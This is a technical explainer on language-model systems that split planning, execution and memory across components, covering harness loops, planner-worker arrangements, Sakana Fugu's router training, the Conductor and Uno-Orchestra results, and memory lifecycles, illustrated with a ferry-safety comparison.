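# Language-model systems that divide memory, planning and execution among separate components, and how outsiders can check what a provider runs

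## What is divided, and how it differs from a single model

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and continues it. Many products that carry one model's name answer a single request by making several calls to one or more models. One call produces a plan, others search the web or write code, and ordinary software passes text between them and stores notes for later. Developers divide the work mainly to keep long tasks within a model's input limit and to save expensive models for the hard parts, but whether this helps has to be measured. The terminology is unsettled, so this section follows one request through two systems, message by message.

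Suppose a user asks a system to compare the safety records of three ferry operators, A, B and C. A fair comparison needs each operator's accidents and number of sailings, since a company that sails ten times as often will probably have more accidents.

### One model in a loop

In the simpler system a single model has a search tool, and a program around the model runs the searches.

| Model call | What the input contains | What the model writes |
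|---|---|---|
| 1 | Instructions, a description of the search tool, the user's request | A search for accidents involving A |
| 2 | All of the above, plus the first search and its results | A search for accidents involving B |
| 3 | All of the above, plus the second search and its results | A search for accidents involving C |
| 4 | All of the above, plus the third search and its results | A search for the yearly sailings of all three |
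| 5 | All of the above, plus the fourth search and its results | The comparison, which the program shows to the user |

The *model* is only the part that turns the middle column into the right-hand column. Its *context window* is the text it can use in one call, which has a fixed maximum size. Developers measure that size in *tokens*, the words and word fragments that models read and write, and providers usually bill by the token.

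The middle column keeps growing because the model carries nothing over from one call to the next. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *ReWOO* that the commercial interfaces of the time were stateless, so the program had to resend the whole history after every search. If the instructions and request take $b$ tokens and each search with its results adds $s$, then $k$ calls send $kb + s\,k(k-1)/2$ tokens in all. With round figures of 1,000 for $b$ and 2,000 for $s$, the five calls send 25,000 tokens, although the last input is only 9,000 tokens long. Providers can cache the repeated part to avoid recomputing it, but it still takes up room in the context window.

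The searches are also text. A *tool call* is model output in an agreed format, which the surrounding program recognises and carries out with its own network access and passwords. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) formally describes the loop as one in which the model, given the history and any stored memory, produces at each step either a tool call with its arguments or a final answer that ends the run.

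The program that runs this loop is called the *harness*. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) lists four conditions a harness must meet: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the context window; and controls such as limits and checks. All four must operate during the task, which excludes the "evaluation harness" that scores a model's work afterwards. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) emphasizes the third condition and treats the rest of the harness as a means of giving the model the right context at each step.

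### A planner, two workers and a memory store

The second system handles the same request with three components.

| Step | Component | What its input contains | What it writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Planning instructions, a list of workers, the user's request | Two subtasks: list each operator's accidents since 2016; find each operator's yearly sailings |
| 2 | Worker 1 | Research instructions, the search tool, the accident subtask | Three searches in turn, each followed by a new call with the results added; then a full accident list and a two-line report |
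| 3 | Worker 2, at the same time | Research instructions, the search tool, the sailings subtask | One search; then a short report with the figures, which for C stop in 2022 |
| 4 | Planner | The request, its own plan, both reports | A tool call to read the accident list |
| 5 | Planner | All of step 4, plus the accident list | The comparison |

Between steps 2 and 4, the harness saves the accident list in a *memory store*, which is any place outside the context window from which a component can read information back. It may be just a text file or a small database. The list has no effect on the planner's output until step 5, when the harness copies it into the planner's window.

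The *planner* turns the request into subtasks and may revise them. A *worker* carries out a subtask, usually with tools. The *orchestrator* is whatever assigns the subtasks, passes information along and determines when to stop. Here the planner and the harness share that job, and in many systems the planner does most of it.

The number of agents in this table depends on the definition of *agent*. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports that a formula defining an agent as a model plus a harness spread in early 2026. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly defines an agent as a system that wraps one or more model calls with external interaction, so the whole table could be a single agent. Weber (2026), in *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems*, applies the word to any part that takes a prompt and returns a response, with or without tools,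 so the table has three agents under that definition. *Component* is the safer word for one model call, or a series of them, with its own instructions, inputs and permissions.

Division does not by itself save tokens. With the same round figures, and assuming 1,000 tokens each for the plan with its reports and for the accident list, the second system sends about 26,000 tokens over its nine model calls, compared with 25,000 for the first. However, no input exceeds 7,000 tokens, and the planner's never exceeds 3,000, because the search results stay in the workers' windows. The risk is that a worker omits something the planner needs. If one of the accident pages mentions that B had chartered the ship to A on the day of the collision, and worker 1 leaves this out of its list, the planner cannot correct the comparison. The single model would still have had the page in its window when it wrote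 the answer.

### Four ways to arrange the components

Weber's survey covers 22 systems and gives definitions precise enough to distinguish the common arrangements. Weber classified the systems alone, partly from vendors' descriptions, so the definitions deserve more trust than the classification of any one product.

In a *router-worker* system, a router matches the request to one of a fixed set of tasks and passes it to the worker for that task, with no planning step. The whole ferry request would go to, say, a company-research worker, whose reply would be the answer. Weber finds this design in most products labelled "copilot", typically with two model calls per task. Outside the survey, "router" more often means a component that chooses a *model*, for instance a cheap one for easy questions and an expensive one for hard ones. Weber also notes such routers behind chat products. One router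 can do both jobs, but a router that picks among tasks may well send them all to the same model.

In an *orchestrator-worker* system, a central component splits the request into subtasks and writes the workers' prompts. The workers may run in parallel, and another component may merge their results. The ferry table fits this description as long as the planner uses the workers' reports without requesting more work. But worker 2 found no sailings for C after 2022. If the planner responds by adding a subtask, such as a search of port authority statistics, before writing the comparison, the system becomes what Weber calls *planner-executor*, in which workers return feedback and the planner revises the plan and delegates again until the result is good enough.

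A system's name alone doesn't show whether its plan can change after work has begun, because Weber's terms differ from common usage. Weber's planner-executor involves replanning, but elsewhere a system with a planner and an executor need not. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual centrally controlled system as plan-then-execute. The planner produces a graph in which each node is a subtask and each edge shows whose output feeds whom, and execution follows the graph. In the paper's own prototype, which has one planner and four execution agents for code, mathematics, search and common sense, a person prompts the revisions. Anthropic's developers call its Research feature orchestrator-worker, while Weber places it nearer to planner-executor because its lead agent revises the strategy as findings arrive.

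The fourth arrangement, a worker that consults a stronger *adviser*, has no entry of its own in Weber's list. A cheaper model does the whole task and turns to a more capable one at difficult points. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* presents it as an inversion of the pattern in which a large model delegates to small ones. The messages, which Anthropic's *Advisor tool* sets out for developers, are unlike those of ordinary delegation:

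1. The cheaper model, which Anthropic calls the executor, emits a tool call with an empty input. It poses no question.
2. Anthropic's server runs the adviser under separate instructions and supplies the executor's full transcript, including the tool results so far.
3. The adviser, which has no tools, returns a plan or a correction.
4. The executor continues with the advice in its context.

In the ferry case, a small model working alone might stop at the missing figures for C. The advice might be to compare all three operators only up to 2022, and the small model would still do the remaining searches and write the answer. "Executor" here means the component in charge, but in Weber's scheme it means a subordinate.

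*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes advising from routing and cascading. Routing chooses which model will act before the task starts, and cascading hands the task to a stronger model when a check rejects the weaker one's answer. An adviser never takes over the task. In the paper's system, a small learned controller, rather than the executor, decides whether to consult the adviser before a step, when progress stalls and just before delivery.

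Real products mix these forms. Weber found that the coding agents of four major providers all run a single model in a loop, like the one in the first ferry table, with subagents among the model's tools.

### What "separate" can mean

People use the same terms for some unrelated techniques. A *mixture-of-experts* network has, in some of its layers, many parallel blocks of parameters called experts, and a small gate, often also called a router, activates a few of them for each token. These experts have no instructions of their own and don't send each other messages. They are parts of one network, work within one call, and share one context window. *Merging* is even less like a system of separate components. Engineers combine the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them, and deploy the result, so there is only one model by the time a request arrives.

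One model that plays several roles in a single conversation is a harder case. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes a workflow as a graph of agents, each a triple $(b, p, \tau)$ of base model, system prompt and set of tools. The graph's edges fix who passes what to whom. If every agent has the same $b$, the workflow is homogeneous, and the paper asks whether one model could act out all the parts in turn. It proves that this gives the same distribution of transcripts under three conditions:

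- tools behave deterministically;
- the choice of the next agent depends only on the visible history and tool outputs;
- the model's sampling is deterministic or uses shared randomness.

The proof is short. At each step both systems put the same text to the same model, so they cannot diverge.

The proof depends on every agent having "the same text", meaning the common history. In the ferry system, worker 2 had no accident pages in its window, but a single conversation that played both workers would include them. The paper's practical procedure keeps all earlier turns, so each role has more text in its window than an isolated worker would. The extra text may improve the answer or clutter it, but the equivalence no longer follows from the proof.

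A claim that components are separate can mean any of three things. They may have separate *weights*, the numerical parameters learned in training, so different models do the work. They may have separate *contexts*, where each call receives text that the others do not. Or they may have only separate *prompts*, where one model continues one shared history under changing instructions.

Weights and contexts vary independently. The two ferry workers could run on the same model and still have separate contexts. Anthropic's adviser and executor are normally different models, but they read largely the same transcript. Weights and contexts can also be partly shared. *ForkKV* (2026) deals with systems in which all agents use the same base model, but each adds a small set of task-specific weights, called a LoRA module. The agents' contexts start with the same long text, such as a large body of code,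 and then branch.

The benefits of dividing a system depend on whether its components have different weights, separate contexts or only separate prompts. Different weights give some reason to expect one component to catch another's mistakes, since copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. Separate contexts are needed to keep a promise that the planner never receives a customer's files, or to relieve a crowded context window, and they are possible even if every component runs on the same model. Separate prompts alone provide none of these benefits, though they may still help to organise the work. An outside test that identifies a model by its style of output can provide evidence about weights, but it will not reveal whether two workers on the same model received different text.

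### From blackboards to MemGPT

Systems that divide a problem among specialists with a common memory are decades older than language models. Hearsay-II, a speech-recognition project of the 1970s, led to the *blackboard* design, in which specialist modules post partial solutions to a shared data structure and a control component selects which module runs next. A memory store that both ferry workers could read and write would be a small blackboard. Today's systems also descend from cognitive architectures, programs that imitate the organisation of human thought. Mokaria, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Foundations and Frontiers of Multimodal Agentic Frameworks*, trace today's orchestrators to the idea of an executive function that reasons, plans and manages memory. Symbolic planners of the 1990s could already break a goal into subtasks, but they coped badly with uncertainty and relied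 on hand-written rules, which language models do not need in order to plan.

In 2023 three systems applied these ideas to language models, and each divided something different. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, March 2023) used ChatGPT as a controller that listed tasks and their dependencies, chose a model for each task from descriptions on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and summarised the results. The controller and workers needed separate weights because many of the workers handled images or sound. In ReWOO (Xu and colleagues, May 2023), a planner wrote the entire plan before any tool ran, with placeholders for evidence. Workers filled the placeholders, and a "solver" read the plans and evidence together and answered. The main experiments used GPT-3.5 throughout, so the planner and solver had separate contexts but the same weights. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues,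 October 2023) used only one model. It treated the context window as a computer's main memory and an external database as its disk, and the model issued function calls to move text between them. The project later became the Letta platform (*Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026).

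## Planning: dividing the task and choosing who does each part

Planning, the first step in both HuggingGPT and ReWOO, involves choosing how to divide the work and which worker gets each part. Some systems make both choices in one piece of text, while others choose only which worker acts next and leave the division to the workers.

### What a planner receives and writes

A planner may receive a view of the environment it is planning for, along with the request, its instructions and the list of workers. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a web-browsing system in which the planner receives the task and a screenshot of the opening page and writes one plan. At each step, a separate executor receives that plan and the current state of the browser and chooses the next action, with a limit of 30 actions per task.

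The harness has to be able to act on the plan, which at a minimum lists the subtasks. The plan often also specifies a worker for each subtask and the earlier results that worker should receive.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) points out that when a planner hands its plan to a general-purpose executor, the software doesn't enforce the plan, which is only text in the executor's context window. A run can therefore fail because the plan was bad or because the executor departed from a good one, and you can't tell which from a score for the final answer. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) treats adherence to the plan as a property of the whole run, in which the system has to repeat, skip or revise a step at each point, and a model that scores better on single calls won't necessarily do this better.

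### Lists, graphs and task networks

The simplest plan is an ordered list of steps. For the ferry request, the steps might be to find the accidents, find the sailings, and compare the two. A list doesn't show which steps could run at the same time or which earlier results a step needs, so the harness has to either run the steps in order and pass every earlier result to each one, or rely on rules that a programmer wrote beforehand.

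A *dependency graph* adds that information. Each edge runs from one subtask to another that uses its output. In the ferry graph, both searches have edges to the comparison but not to each other, so two workers can search in parallel. The graph must not contain a cycle, because subtasks in a cycle would wait for each other forever.

This approach is weakest when the planner doesn't foresee a dependency. In the ferry example, worker 2 found no sailings for operator C after 2022. Suppose C changed its name that year, and the accident reports mention the new name. The sailings search then depends on the accident search, although nothing in the request suggested it. Without an edge between the two searches, worker 2 keeps searching for the old name even though worker 1's results contain the new one. Adding the edge solves the problem, but the searches must then run one after the other.

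*HTN-Orchestrate* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts the *hierarchical task network*, an idea from the symbolic planners of the 1970s, to language models. The network is $\mathcal{T} = (V, E_h, E_d)$, where the nodes $V$ are tasks, the hierarchy edges $E_h$ connect each task to its subtasks, and the dependency edges $E_d$ connect siblings when one depends on the other's result. A language model breaks tasks into subtasks during the run. A task at the bottom of the tree is ready when it is pending and all its prerequisites have finished. A parent task receives its result only after every child has returned one.

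The planner in this system breaks a task into smaller ones only when the results it depends on are available. One test question asked about an author of a 1993 role-playing-game supplement who later wrote a children's book, and about his father's radio programme. The system found the supplement's four authors, then wrote a subtask to check which of them had published a children's book in 2015. A variant that had to write the whole plan at the start didn't have the names, so it planned a separate search for children's authors with role-playing credits and a task to reconcile the two sets of candidates. Both versions answered correctly, but the variant ran five bottom-level tasks instead of four.

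A prerequisite counts as finished even when its worker found only part of the answer, so a later subtask may start from incomplete evidence. The network records whether each result is resolved or still open, and the planner can use this to decide whether to look again.

### Planning everything first, or one step at a time

*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) uses the term *full-horizon* for planning that produces the whole plan before execution and *single-step* for planning that decides only the next action. ReWOO is full-horizon, while the single model that handled the ferry request in a loop is single-step and never wrote a plan.

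Full-horizon planning needs fewer planner calls, lets the harness see which steps can run in parallel, and allows a person or a program to check the plan before execution. However, the plan has to rely on guesses about what the workers will find. Single-step planning can use each result as it arrives, but every step requires another model call with a longer history. According to *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, developers now often regard single-step planning as the more robust default, while researchers still study full-horizon planning because it costs less to run and its plans can be verified in advance. Many systems combine the two approaches, for example by starting with a global plan and switching to single steps when execution fails.

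Systems also differ in what triggers a revision of the plan, and Deng and colleagues survey several rules. Plan-and-Act revises the plan after every step the executor takes. ADaPT splits a subtask further only if a worker has tried it directly and failed. If execution fails, or the findings leave no plausible answer under the current network, HTN-Orchestrate's planner can also discard the network, keep a summary of the supported findings and build a new network. In the published experiments, it was allowed to do this once per question.

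Without such a rule, a system may keep following a plan whose assumptions no longer hold. A planner that has seen only a website's opening page may include a step that the site doesn't allow. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) tested what happens when web agents replan after exploring. Perfect matches with human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, and from 67.7% to 59.0% for plans in PDDL, a formal planning language. Yet the agents completed significantly more subgoals with the new plans. Resemblance to a human plan is evidently a poor guide to whether a plan will work on a particular site.

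HTN-Orchestrate provides a more direct comparison, because one of its variants changes only *when* the planner breaks tasks down. The full system waits for results before planning the details, while the variant plans everything upfront. On 200 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, the full system answered 92.0% correctly and the variant 90.5%, a difference of three questions that could easily be chance. With upfront planning, the median time per question rose from 25.2 to 30.0 minutes, and the median number of worker calls from 14 to 16. On this evidence, waiting for results probably saves some work, but its effect on accuracy is uncertain.

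The system rebuilt its network on 35 of the 200 questions and answered 27 of those correctly. One of them asked for a song on a music blog's list. The original plan included a search for the right post but didn't find it. The planner kept the candidate albums and the rejected posts and built a new network, which added a search based on the blog's weekly feature. This time the post search found the list. A variant without rebuilding returned the wrong song, and it scored 2.5 points lower overall, a difference of five questions. Rebuilding is also a warning sign, because it occurred on half of the questions the system got wrong and 14.7% of those it got right.

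### Fugu: choosing a worker at each turn

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, sells two orchestrators under the name Sakana Fugu. The faster one, called simply Fugu, writes no text, unlike the planners described so far. Customers call either product as if it were one model, but the endpoint uses a pool of other companies' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

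Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) explains how Fugu chooses a worker model. When a language model reads text, it computes a long vector of numbers at each position, called a *hidden state*, which encodes the text up to that point. Normally the model's output layer converts this vector into probabilities for the next token. Fugu's developers added a small second output layer, the selection head, which converts the hidden state into one score for each worker model. The harness uses these scores to decide which worker receives the request. The head can use the hidden state at an early position, so Fugu doesn't have to generate a reply token by token, which is slow.

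On a longer task, Fugu acts as a model router that chooses a worker again at every turn. In one command-line exercise, which required merging two branches of code, GPT-5.5 set up the files and started the merge. When the merge produced a conflict, Fugu switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which rechecked the earlier work and resolved the conflict. Fugu defines no subtasks, so any division of the work happens in the workers' own output. The launch statement, Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, describes Fugu as solving a request directly when that is enough. For the faster product, this can only mean handing the request to a single worker, since a selection head cannot write an answer.

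The design comes from an earlier system by some of the same researchers. In *TRINITY*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a coordinator with 0.6 billion parameters, of which they trained fewer than 20,000. The coordinator's head scores each model it can call and each of three roles. A *thinker* proposes a strategy, a *worker* carries out the concrete steps, and a *verifier* accepts the result or asks for a revision. The run ends when a verifier accepts the result or after a fixed number of turns (five in the experiments). TRINITY reached 86.2% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, a record at the time. Learned selection does not always help. On a set of general reasoning questions in the same tests, an older learned router called RouterDC scored 0.28, while picking a model at random scored 0.32. Fugu dropped TRINITY's roles to save time, so it has no built-in verifier.

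#### Training on single questions

Fugu's training has two stages. For the first, the developers collected questions with known answers and had every worker model attempt each question $n$ times. Let $\bar r_{i,j}$ be the average reward of worker $j$ on question $i$. A softmax converts these averages into target probabilities:

$$p_i(j) = \frac{\exp(\bar r_{i,j}/\tau)}{\sum_{k}\exp(\bar r_{i,k}/\tau)}$$

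The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the target favours the best worker. Suppose three workers average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2, and $\tau$ is set to 0.2 for illustration. Dividing the averages by 0.2 gives 4, 3 and 1, whose exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives targets of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. With $\tau = 1$, the targets would be much closer together, at about 0.42, 0.35 and 0.23.

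Training adjusts the selection head, along with a small number of scaling values inside the language model, so that Fugu's own probabilities $\pi_\theta$ approach the targets. The loss is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence over the question set $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_i \sum_j p_i(j)\,\ln\frac{p_i(j)}{\pi_\theta(j \mid q_i)}$$

The loss is zero when the two distributions agree. If the head gave each of the three workers a probability of one third, the loss on this question would be about 0.38, and training would raise the best worker's probability.

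Soft targets preserve the difference between a worker that averaged 0.6 and one that averaged 0.2, whereas a single "correct" label would count both as equally wrong. But the softmax depends only on the differences between rewards, so averages of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 would give the same targets as 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. If every worker fails a question completely, the target is an even split and the head learns nothing about which worker to prefer. The formula also leaves out price, so an expensive worker and a cheap one with equal averages get equal targets.

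#### Evolution on whole tasks

A model's answers to single questions don't show how it behaves in the middle of a long job. Some models plan well but are less reliable at editing files or reacting to error messages. For the second stage, Sakana AI built complete tasks from multi-turn sessions in coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex. The reward is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 otherwise, and individual turns have no labels for which worker would have been the right choice.

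The developers used an evolutionary method called sep-CMA-ES, which needs only the final reward:

1. Start from the current parameters and make a set of altered copies by adding random noise, with a separate noise scale for each parameter.
2. Run each copy on whole tasks several times and average the final rewards.
3. Average the best copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and use the result as the next starting point.

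Xu and colleagues had used the same method for TRINITY. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates an improvement direction for every parameter, but each parameter has only a tiny effect on a yes-or-no reward, so its estimates were mostly noise. Xu and colleagues' method is practical only because it trains so few parameters. For a head of about 10,000 parameters, they assume 32 copies per round and 16 runs of each, or 512 complete runs per round, and every run may involve several calls to large models. Fugu's first training stage also helps, because it starts the search near a good solution.

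### Fugu-Ultra: writing a workflow

Fugu-Ultra, the slower product, does write a plan. Its format comes from the Conductor, a planner that Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, trained with reinforcement learning. After some reasoning, the model writes three lists of equal length: the workers, the subtasks and the *access lists*, which determine what earlier results each worker receives. Fugu-Ultra's workflows can have up to five steps. A three-step workflow for the ferry request could look like this:

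```
model_id    = [1, 0, 2]
subtasks    = ["List each operator's accidents since 2016",
               "Find each operator's yearly sailings since 2016",
               "Work out accidents per 100,000 sailings and compare"]
access_list = [[], [], ["all"]]
```

Model 1 gets the accident search and model 0 gets the sailings search. Both have empty access lists, so neither receives the other's work. Model 2 receives both earlier subtasks and their answers as past messages in its context, and its output becomes the reply to the user. The access lists represent the edges of a dependency graph. The planner could handle C's change of name only by putting the first subtask on the second's access list before any search has revealed the change.

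A single workflow therefore has the usual weakness of a plan made in advance. The Conductor can avoid this by naming itself as a worker. It then receives its earlier workflow and the last worker's response, and either returns that response or writes a new workflow, up to a set number of times. Fugu-Ultra's framework also lets the orchestrator act as a worker. Deng and colleagues class the Conductor with planners that decide the structure before or independently of execution, which is accurate for a single workflow but not for the version that calls itself.

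Sakana AI gives several examples of Fugu-Ultra's workflows. In one, GPT-5.5 set up a server for Python packages and reported that it was reachable. Fugu-Ultra then had Claude Opus 4.8 list the concrete risks in this work, and Opus found that the reachability check had reached a leftover server process instead. GPT-5.5 finished the job with these findings in its context. In another example, Opus searched deep in the server code for the cause of a login fault but did not find it. Fugu-Ultra then had GPT-5.5 examine the problem afresh, under isolation rules that limited what it received from the earlier work, and GPT-5.5 located the fault in the client. Sakana AI selected these examples, so they do not show how often an extra step changes the outcome.

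#### Reward and training

The reward for a workflow has three levels:

| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| The harness cannot parse the lists | 0 |
| The lists are well formed but the final answer is wrong | 0.5 |
| The lists are well formed and the final answer is correct | 1 |

*Group-relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) compares workflows written for the same question. The model writes several workflows, the harness runs them all, and each workflow's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four workflows earn 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, the average is 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.35, and the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training then makes the model more likely to write the first workflow and less likely to write the last, with a limit on how far one update can change the probabilities. Many GRPO set-ups also penalise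 the model for moving away from its starting point, but Sakana AI left that penalty out.

The half point matters early in training. The model learns nothing from a question if all the workflows in its group get the same reward. The half point gives them different rewards when none is correct but the harness can run only some of them.

The reward does not account for money or time. A five-step workflow that answers an easy question correctly gets the same reward as a one-step workflow that does so, which means the reward does not discourage needless delegation. The reward is also a single number for the whole workflow, so if the accident search was good but the comparison was careless, training makes the text of both subtasks less likely.

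Nielsen and colleagues used only 960 problems and 200 rounds of updates to train the Conductor, a planner with 7 billion parameters. The worker models it directed included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. It averaged 77.27 across seven benchmarks, against 74.78 for GPT-5, the best single worker. On each benchmark, it beat the best worker for that benchmark by about 0.4 to 2.7 points. The small planner could do better than much larger models because those models solved the problems for it.

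### Prompted planners and trained planners

HTN-Orchestrate shows how far prompting can go. Its planner is an ordinary open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, without special training. Prompts tell it how to expand tasks, and the surrounding software keeps track of the network. Deng and colleagues compared it with two other arrangements of the same model:

| Arrangement | BrowseComp (accuracy, %) | PRL-Bench, physics research (rubric score) |
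|---|---|---|
| One agent in a loop | 73.93 | 36.13 |
| Main agent dispatching parallel subagents | 87.28 | 35.81 |
| HTN-Orchestrate | 89.73 | 46.00 |

On BrowseComp, most of the improvement came from having several agents, and the explicit task network added only 2.45 points. On the physics benchmark, by contrast, subagents without a structured plan did no better than one agent, and the whole gain appeared with HTN-Orchestrate. A plausible reason is that web searches divide easily into independent parts, while steps in a physics problem depend on each other. Apodex, a company that supported this work, also developed both of the other arrangements in the table, so an independent replication would be useful.

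*Uno-Orchestra* (Cui, Xie and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training a planner helps. The experiment started with a general 7-billion-parameter model and kept the worker pool and prompt format constant. With prompting alone, the model averaged 48.1% over 13 benchmarks. After it was trained to imitate 61,201 successful runs by a stronger orchestrator, it averaged 61.3%, and after reinforcement learning, 77.0%. Training makes a large difference for a small planner, but the experiment doesn't show whether a much stronger model with good prompts would need it.

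Uno-Orchestra addresses needless delegation. At each turn, the model either answers by itself or writes a small dependency graph that assigns each subtask a worker model and a type of action, such as reasoning or running code. Independent subtasks run in parallel, and the results return to the model, which can then revise the plan. A correct answer earns a reward between 0.9 and 1, with cheaper runs earning more, and a wrong answer earns at most 0.1, so the model can't gain by sacrificing correctness to save money. The average question cost about \$0.10, compared with \$1.21 for AgentOrchestra, the strongest hand-designed system in the tests.

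Uno-Orchestra's headline accuracy gain of "roughly 16%" over AgentOrchestra is relative, and amounts to about 11 percentage points. AgentOrchestra still scored slightly higher on two benchmarks of long practical tasks, GAIA (83.4% to 82.0%) and SWE-bench (82.4% to 81.8%). The workers may also have been performing below full strength. Uno-Orchestra scored 66.5% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, with GPT-5.4 in its pool, while Nielsen and colleagues list the older GPT-5, working alone, at 90.8% on the 2025 AIME. The problem sets and output limits differ, but the gap is large, and the main results table of *Uno-Orchestra* has no row for a single strong model. The results support the claim that this planner beats other routers and workflows under the same limits, but they don't show that it beats calling the best model alone.

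During reinforcement learning, Cui and colleagues hid the workers' names behind shuffled labels so that the planner had to learn from results which worker to choose. When they revealed the names in a side experiment on an intermediate version, accuracy rose by less than one point in each domain, while the cost per question rose from \$0.16 to \$0.82. A planner that can read the names apparently learns to pick famous, expensive models even where a cheaper one would do nearly as well.

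#### What current models do badly when they delegate

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested prompted models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task, with 50 examples of each. The main agent had to create subagents, choose a model for each and combine their results. It couldn't use tools itself, and the benchmark hid part of the task material from it, so it had to delegate. GPT-5.4 had the highest average score, 50.49, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 43.51. GPT-5.4 scored only 10.00 at finding the causes of software failures and 10.33 in a treasure hunt that required two types of subagent to cooperate.

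These models are from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The best single agent averaged 24.41, but *SwarmBench* tested only the small models from the worker pool as single agents, not GPT-5.4. It is therefore more useful for comparing orchestrators with each other than for deciding whether to delegate at all.

The paper's most informative results come from a language model that graded each run on how well the main agent divided the task, assigned the parts and combined the results. Combining was consistently the weakest skill, especially when the answer was a long survey or a large table. Dividing the task was hardest in competition mathematics, where the main agent has to find useful intermediate steps before anyone has solved the problem. The paper's checks of how well humans agreed with the grades offer some reassurance, but the grades are still one model's assessment of another's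 work.

Running more subagents at once did not reliably save time. Kimi K2.5 ran the most in parallel, yet Gemini 3 Flash got the largest speed-up with a moderate number. Parallel subagents don't help if they repeat each other's searches or wait for a result that the plan should have scheduled earlier. Spending more didn't guarantee better answers either. Qwen3-30B often cost more than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B and scored lower, because a weak orchestrator causes extra rounds of redundant work.

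Gao and colleagues then tried to improve the prompts using lessons from complete runs. They had a model summarise the runs into general workflows, short practical tips and a profile of each worker model's strengths and weaknesses, and put these in the main agent's context. GPT-5.4 improved on all four tasks they tested, from 10.00 to 16.42 on software failures and from 48.19 to 54.65 on long-text writing, but only from 48.82 to 49.07 on questions about many documents. The runs came from SwarmBench itself, so familiarity with its tasks may explain part of the gain. Removing the worker profiles lowered scores the most, by an average of 2.49 points, compared with 1.75 for the tips and 1.22 for the workflows. The original descriptions of the workers had come from public information, while the profiles were based on how each worker had performed, and this evidence helped the main agent more than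 advice on how to divide the task.

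## Memory: what is kept and which component may read it

The worker profiles that helped GPT-5.4 delegate on SwarmBench were a kind of memory, carried over from earlier runs. Whenever a system keeps text after the call that produced it, the developer must decide what to keep and which later calls receive it.

### Why memory sits outside the context window

A long task eventually produces more text than a context window can hold, and resending the history at every call becomes expensive well before that. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (Żywot, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of supplying the history, using open-weight Qwen3 models. In the first, a single model had all the tools and received the whole conversation at each turn. In the second, an orchestrator received only the tool's name, the subgoal and a brief summary of the result for each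 completed step.

The round figures from the ferry example show how token use diverges. The instructions and request take 1,000 tokens, and each search adds 2,000. Suppose a short record takes 100 tokens, and a separate worker reads each search result once in a 3,000-token call.

| Calls to the main model | Searches | Tokens sent with full history | Tokens sent with short records, including worker calls |
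|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 25,000 | 18,000 |
| 20 | 19 | 400,000 | 96,000 |

Real runs in the experiment were short, and the token saving depended on whether the model wrote out its reasoning before acting. When it did, the 8-billion-parameter model with full history used 19,500 tokens per question, and the divided system used 43% fewer. When it didn't, the full-history model used 10,100 tokens, about as many as the divided system used in any mode.

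The text a model reads also influences what it writes, even when that text is irrelevant. If worker 2 reads worker 1's failed searches before starting, it will probably search along similar lines. Developers have to weigh this against the risk that a worker that reads nothing may repeat work already done.

### One item from writing to deletion

Each step in the life of a stored item can be under the control of a different component:

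1. *Writing.* In the ferry system, the harness saves worker 1's accident list automatically. In MemGPT, the model decides what to save and issues a function call.
2. *Summarising.* Worker 1 writes the two-line report, so the component that did the work also decides what the planner learns about it. In the system that Han, Couturier and colleagues (2026), in *LEGOMem*, describe, a separate model call writes the summary from a log after the task has ended.
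3. *Retrieving.* The ferry planner asks for the accident list through a tool call, which it can do only because the report mentions the list. Software can also retrieve items without a request. The shopping assistant in Pitman de Castro, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Aware Multi-Agent Architecture with LLM-based Orchestration for Conversational Recommendation*, reads its memory before the orchestrator runs, so a customer's old preferences can affect even the first routing decision.
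4. *Inserting.* The harness copies the item into a component's input. A model may request this, but it cannot carry it out.
5. *Deleting.* The harness may drop the oldest text when the window is full, clear the store at the end of a task, or mark an entry as replaced. The ferry system has no rule for this, so its accident list would stay until somebody removed it.

The right time to delete an item depends on what it contains.

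| Kind of memory | Ferry example | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Running state of the task | Accidents finished; C's sailings missing after 2022 | A component fails to update it after a step |
| Record of a past event | A search of the port register on Monday returned nothing | It remains true but no longer matters |
| Stored fact | C's current name | The world changes |
| Reusable procedure | Get accidents and sailings, then compare only the years that all operators cover | The tools or the type of task change |

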